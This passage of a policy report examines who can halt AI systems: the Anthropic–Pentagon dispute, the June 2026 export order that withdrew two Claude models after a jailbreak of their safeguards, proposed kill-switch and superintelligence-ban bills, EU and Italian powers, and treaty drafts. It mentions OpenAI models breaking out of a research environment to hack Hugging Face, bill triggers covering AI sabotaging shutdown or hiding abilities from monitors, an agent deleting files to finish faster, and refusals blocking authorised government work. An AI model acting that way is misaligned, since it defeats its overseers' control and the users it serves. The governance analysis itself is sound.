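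Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff three days later to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days.

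Other companies were ready to take over. xAI had agreed that week to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement for classified networks on the night of 27 February. Altman said that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounds close to what Anthropic had wanted. But OpenAI had also accepted the principle that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, and the agreement's limits referred largely to existing law and policy.

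Anthropic's refusal therefore deprived the Pentagon of one supplier but did not halt its use of AI. Claude was still hard to replace quickly, or the Pentagon would not have allowed up to six months for the change. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in requiring it to keep providing Claude for that long while banning other contractors from using Claude. Anthropic also presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

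### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had acted under two laws. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation before hearing the case.

 

MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war.

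At the hearing in May, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had given itself an "operational veto" over military operations through a "remote kill switch" in Claude. The judges seemed critical of this argument, and Courthouse News expected the Pentagon to lose. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes a broader argument about trust, in which Sharon Swingle, for the government, warned that Anthropic might draw new red lines later. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first.

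The California court ruled first, on 27 August, and largely in Anthropic's favour. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that the alleged kill switch did not exist. Anthropic had no backdoor into the Claude models that the Pentagon was running and could not see how the Pentagon used them. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

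On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law defines this as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was under way. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

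The courts disagreed mainly about which facts mattered. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered, while Katsas considered what it might build into the models it supplied. The evidence of past refusals is fairly weak. In the incident that the government cited repeatedly in California, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But Katsas did not need proof of sabotage. The majority held that it was up to the president and the defence secretary to weigh such risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

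Neither ruling cancels the other. The government told the appeals court in early September that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). It was expected to appeal the California decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November.

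If the appeals ruling stands, providers will have a strong reason not to seek a veto over government work. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic had asked for limits on only two uses. If a provider tried to halt all of a government's AI, the government would probably respond more harshly, including by trying to compel the provider to continue.

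### Europe prepares for a cut-off

European governments have the opposite worry, that an American provider might obey an order from Washington to cut them off. Many are therefore interested in sovereign clouds, which aim to keep data and operations under local control. American companies have tried to meet this demand. In April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other data centres and designed to keep working if it loses contact with the rest of the world.

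Such a cloud protects customers from a broken connection, but its owner is still an American company that must obey American law. European-owned clouds would offer better protection, but they are small. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers held about 15 per cent of their home market, compared with about 70 per cent for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European providers that offer AI computing also tend to buy American chips. The French company Mistral, for example, announced in 2025 that it would build its cloud with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

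Sovereign clouds reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American chip designers. They also increase the number of providers that would have to join a worldwide halt through the cloud. Microsoft could disable services for an Israeli unit, and Anthropic could turn away Chinese-owned companies, but neither could control what those customers did with another supplier.

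## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Claude models worldwide

In the 2025 cases, Microsoft and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves whom to cut off. In June 2026 the US government made the decision for Anthropic, and every customer in the world lost access to two models. The order stopped Anthropic from running those models for customers but not from training new ones.

### From launch to withdrawal

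Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling hacking.

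*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies had contacted senior officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

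Events moved quickly on Friday 12 June. The first entry below is the account of a source at Anthropic.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from them |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
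| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable |

Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June 2026, about three and a half hours after the order arrived and roughly a day after Amazon warned the White House. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived and announces the withdrawal on the same date. The outage tracker IsDown's copy of the company's notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is stamped 12:50 am on 13 June in Universal Time, which was 8:50 pm on 12 June in Washington. This difference probably explains why some later accounts, including Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), put the withdrawal a day after the order.

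The order did not bar American citizens or permanent residents from using the two models. Anthropic withdrew the models from them too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running.

### Eighteen days of controls

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asked what evidence Lutnick had, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

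Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that let a list of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. The letter also allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable stayed under the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

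The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable to users worldwide the next day. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work with them and a large allocation of compute. When the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government on when Glasswing's other partners could regain access to Mythos, so officials kept some influence over access even without an order.

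### A confidential letter that takes effect at once

The order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, uses such letters to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment period that a new regulation normally involves.

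BIS had often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concerned particular customers, and broader public rules often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and those on the company's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy that Bloomberg had obtained. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

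Very few people had to agree to the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter without their approval. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of this one (S&P Global, 2026). The government was therefore a single veto holder, with no quorum to catch a mistake. Armstrong's argument that later checks limit the damage from one party's error applies only weakly here, because the department that imposed the controls also decided when to lift them.

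### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

American export law covers technology that a company sends abroad or, under the "deemed export" rule, releases to a foreign person inside the United States. Someone who uses Claude online sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has exported anything in that case.

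BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule under which merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. For comparison, it notes that the deemed-export rule for ordinary software covers source code, which people can read, but not the object code that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code. The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which also suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use.

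The government could reply that access can give away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained of this practice, so it would struggle to deny the risk. Rozenshtein suggests another possible reply, that an answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The user clearly receives the answer, so the government would not need to show that access is a release. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

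Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, and neither clearly fits the order. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that goes with it. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision to every country.

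Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the letter and told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". BIS's own earlier advice makes Bullock's view the more convincing one on ordinary customers' access. An order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers.

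On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later. These legal doubts had not slowed the withdrawal, because Anthropic complied before arguing against the order. Waiting for a judge would have risked prosecution.

### A serious breach or a narrow flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account on X (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed controls. An official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call and said that the government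 had made its own assessment of the risks.

Anthropic's source remembers the day differently, saying that a 1 pm call set a deadline but gave no details of the threat. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models already had. It later tested several of those models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also confirmed that the report had come from Amazon's researchers.

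Both sides therefore agree that Amazon found a flaw and that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials first asked. They disagree about how serious the flaw was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to deal with it.

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler had pointed to CAISI when a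 congresswoman asked who assessed such risks.

There is still a reasonable case for the government's caution. Fable was the same model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a way past them that worked for many kinds of request. Even a small flaw might have been an early warning. Amazon's part in the affair also deserves some weight, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a false alarm. But the order covered only Anthropic's models, although Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

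An administration official explained to Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Critics suspected another reason because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed doubt that officials had been seriously frightened.

Officials had other complaints about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. Amazon's report may therefore have influenced the timing of the order more than the decision to issue it.

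On the published evidence, this looks like a false halt. The government has not released its assessment, which could change that. But if officials had feared a danger that only Mythos-level abilities could cause, adding one classifier would seem a modest reason to let the model return.

### Users, allies and foreign buyers

Most people who lost Fable could switch to something else within minutes. Notion, which makes note-taking and work-management software, disabled Fable shortly after 11 pm Washington time that Friday and moved its customers' AI agents to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Notion closed the incident on 1 July, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Anthropic said it had deployed the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people, so even a mild inconvenience affected many people.

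Mythos was harder to replace. Several allied governments had been relying on it to find weaknesses in critical systems before attackers did. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access, then lost it within days. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight" (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

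A week before the order, President Trump had told American national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that US forces depend on. Just Security points out that the government then compelled Anthropic to cut off allied governments' access to the two models, which is the kind of disruption it would not let any supplier cause for the United States.

Foreign companies have a similar problem. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors, some of which publish their weights. An interruption of less than three weeks probably led few customers to switch by itself. But it gave customers a new reason to keep an alternative ready, as Farrell and Newman would predict whenever a government uses a hub against the people who depend on it.

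### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for testing new models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. By its express terms, the executive order created no mandatory licensing or advance approval.

OpenAI's next release makes the system look less voluntary. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. OpenAI agreed to the delay without receiving an export order. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing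 System*.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such steps together amount to licensing, since the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 launched. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports this view. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

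OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, and it described the limited launch as a short-term step. The arrangement also lacked the published criteria and appeals process of a real licensing system, which is much of what critics dislike about it. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

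This informal power is limited as a way to halt AI because it applies only when a company wants to offer a model to customers. Chatham House points out that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of more capable models, which a company can keep training and using itself.

### The order against the six tests

The order did well on most of the six tests for a chokepoint as a way to halt Fable and Mythos, but badly as a way to halt AI in general.

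| Test | Halting the two models | Halting AI everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input essential? | Yes, nobody could use them without Anthropic's permission | No, people could use other models |
| Is there no substitute in time? | Few for the hardest security work, many for everything else | Rival and open-weight models were already available |
| Does control reach every user? | Yes, all customers in all countries | No, the letter bound one company |
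| Can the holder withdraw it after delivery? | Yes, customers never had the weights | Not once a developer has published the weights |
| Is withdrawal fast enough? | Yes, about three and a half hours | Only for models under such an order |
| Is the holder free to act? | The government was, Anthropic was not | Washington has no similar hold over Chinese developers |

The order was most impressive for its speed, ending public use of a leading model in one evening. Unlike an off-switch in a chip, it needed no new technology. It also did not depend on Anthropic's agreement, since the company obeyed even though it thought the order was a mistake.

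The order's worldwide reach was partly an accident. It imposed a licence requirement for foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone only because it could not tell which users were foreign. If model companies start verifying nationality, a similar order would leave American users connected. The government would then find such an order easier to issue, because fewer American voters and companies would complain, but the order would no longer stop the model everywhere.

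Open-weight models are harder to control. If Lutnick had sent the same letter to the developer of GLM-5.2, every downloaded copy would have kept running even if the developer had fully complied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with these models, but only at the right chokepoints.

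## Laws and treaty drafts that give someone the power to halt AI

The Commerce Department used an export law to cut off worldwide access to two models, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had the authority to do so. Other laws and treaty drafts explicitly name an official, a court or a group of governments that could stop AI systems, but only the European Union's is in force.

Two bills are before the U.S. Congress. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order companies to shut down or slow their models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by independent senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic congressman Greg Casar, would outlaw AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Anthropic also circulated a draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

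| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt | Homeland security secretary | The law itself, then a new department | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | European Commission |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A banned ability, or no federal approval | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Whatever makes it "necessary and appropriate" |
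| What stops | Running | Training and running | Release or use | Supply and use in the EU |
| Which systems | Over $100 million of compute, from companies earning $500 million from them | Advanced AI of any origin | Over 10²⁵ operations in training | General-purpose models offered in the EU |
| Speed | Order stands during an appeal | No order needed | After a ruling, for 45 days at first | No timetable, talks usually first |
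| Review | The secretary, then an appeals court | Courts, once someone is charged | The court, beforehand | EU courts, afterwards |
| Status | Bill | Bill | Leaked draft | In force since 2 August 2026 |

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could introduce them again.

### Shutting down a model after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) attributes the timing to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that two of its models had broken out of a closed research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

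The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The power would therefore belong to one person, who could use it after deciding that any of these had occurred:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a system that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage
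- a system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that a system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is so broad that an AI agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner could arguably qualify. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident.

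The list is narrow in that it covers only incidents that have already happened. A model would not qualify merely because it could help someone design a pathogen. Incidents during structured testing don't count either, which would probably have excluded the flaw in Fable, since Amazon's researchers found it by testing the model. Lawyers could argue about whether the OpenAI case qualifies, because the models started out in a research environment and ended up inside another company's systems.

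An order could require a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The listed actions do not mention training. The secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to build in milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These options would reduce the harm from a mistaken halt.

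The bill covers a company only if it offers a system that took more than $100 million of compute to develop and if it earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The revenue test excludes most of the small companies that host open-weight models, and the bill doesn't address copies on private machines. The compute test will exclude more models each year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the low end of Barnett's range, a model that costs $100 million today could be matched for about $33 million next year. The secretary could lower the threshold in response, because the bill calls for an annual update of the definitions.

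A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine is about 15 times the daily AI revenue of the smallest company covered. For OpenAI, which planned to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, it would add about 15 per cent to daily compute spending. A very large developer that expected to win a race could afford to pay, so the bill also lets the attorney general go to court.

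The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in effect meanwhile. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken halt could last until the secretary or the court lifted it.

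The order would go to the company that hosts the model, so it could cut off users in every country. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on foreign talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. A law with "kill switch" in its title would make the diplomats' task harder.

### A ban that needs no order

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules. Neither measure would require anyone to detect an incident or give an order. Once the pause ended, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

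This works like the usage licences in chips, where the system stops unless someone keeps approving it. A president could therefore prolong the pause without believing that AI was dangerous, by never appointing anyone to lead the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress could do the same by never funding it.

The ban also covers systems with any of six "precursor" abilities, including automating or greatly accelerating AI research and getting around restrictions to hack computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors described current models as able to do both. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell. Reason is a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, but the inference follows from the sponsors' own words, and some of the bill's supporters may welcome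 that result.

The bill would make it illegal to develop, fund, deploy or possess such a system. The ban on possession would cover an open-weight model on someone's own computer, which the Kill Switch Act would not. Such copies would be hard to find, and the penalties are meant to make up for that. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

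American criminal law would not stop a laboratory in Beijing, but the bill from Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

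### Making the government prove its case

Anthropic's draft would make a halt much harder to order. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

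According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. A judge who had just heard evidence of an imminent catastrophe would presumably consider that harm anyway, but explicit instructions matter in a close case.

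*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page draft, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. The draft never names Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company was its source. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's published proposals, had been shared with a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law.

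Requiring both the department and a judge to agree makes false halts rarer but missed dangers more common. Suppose each would recognise a real danger 60 per cent of the time and mistake a false alarm for a real danger 5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of ten parties. If they judged independently, the chance of a false halt would drop from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the chance of stopping a real danger from 60 to 36 per cent. In practice the judge would rely heavily on the department's evidence, so both effects would be smaller. A court also can't act on its own, so if the department isn't worried, nobody else can start a halt.

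The draft looks like a response to what happened in June. If the department had needed to prove that Fable was about to cause a catastrophe, it would probably have lost in court, and people everywhere would have kept access to the model. Fable is Anthropic's product, so the company has an obvious interest in that result. Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. After several days of criticism, Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

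Much would also depend on how quickly the department learned of a danger. Stanciuc says evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department would then have to prepare a case and the court would have to hear it, whereas the June order took effect in an evening.

### Europe's power to recall a model

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. This power took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. Providers have until August 2027 to meet the underlying obligations for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

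A provider that does not comply with the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine in the Kill Switch Act.

The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, only the general one that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect stronger reasons for the harsher measure, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, describes recall as a step for serious cases.

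The European Commission does not seem eager to use this power. It calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that it has formal powers. If a provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in competition cases. A provider can also challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

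OpenAI or Google could comply with a recall of a hosted model by blocking users in Europe and continuing to serve everyone else. Companies can work out roughly where a user is much more easily than what passport the user holds, so an EU order would be less likely than the June order to cut off users worldwide by accident. With an open-weight model, the Commission could have only the official download removed.

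Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, so a worried member state would have to persuade it to act. Data-protection law, however, lets national regulators act by themselves, as Italy's did against ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

### How far Italy's regulator reached

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, and the failure to check users' ages. Its president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, subject to later approval by the board. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

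Italy's block came about as close as any AI case has to a halt by one cautious person. It took effect within a day, but only in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose at the same time, so many users probably found one.

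ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had given users more information about their data, a way to keep it out of training, and an age check. The Garante won these concessions from a company on another continent, but OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe, faced a possible fine of up to 4 per cent of its turnover, and could satisfy the regulator without changing the model much. The Garante had no authority to order OpenAI to stop running ChatGPT everywhere, and OpenAI would have had strong reason to fight such an order.

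In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores controlled by two American companies, Apple and Google.

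The order had almost no effect on the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, its leading model at the time, and Microsoft was already offering R1 on its own cloud. Italians could therefore legally use R1 without sending data to China. That satisfied the Garante's privacy concern, but would not have helped if the Garante had thought R1 was dangerous.

### Agreements between governments

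A treaty could reach further than any national regulator. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if developers build it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's draft, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI, so the agreement would mainly halt training.

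Members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. This threshold is low enough that a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴-operation limit, if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sixteen H100s also don't have enough memory for one copy of Kimi K3, so in principle inspectors would know about most of the places where a model of that size could run without special tricks. Members could start with inspections and chip records, since the hardware controls that would make monitoring easier don't exist yet.

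The draft's limits would apply from the beginning, so no member would need to order a halt. Either the United States or China could end the halt by leaving and resuming training, because the other would then have little reason to stay, and restraint would again follow the weakest-link rule. But if lifting the halt required both countries' consent, the more cautious one could keep everyone's training stopped for as long as the other stayed in the treaty. The draft also provides for action against states that endanger the ban, which gives states outside the treaty some reason to comply.

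Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The claim of technical sufficiency has become harder to defend since 2025. A limit on training computation protects people only if models trained below it stay harmless, and better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

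*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system to prevent the training of dangerously powerful AI by restricting access to compute. It would combine technical limits on how many operations chips perform, licences that work offline, tracking of chips and their users, and legal measures such as export controls and caps on chip production. Independent checks would verify compliance.

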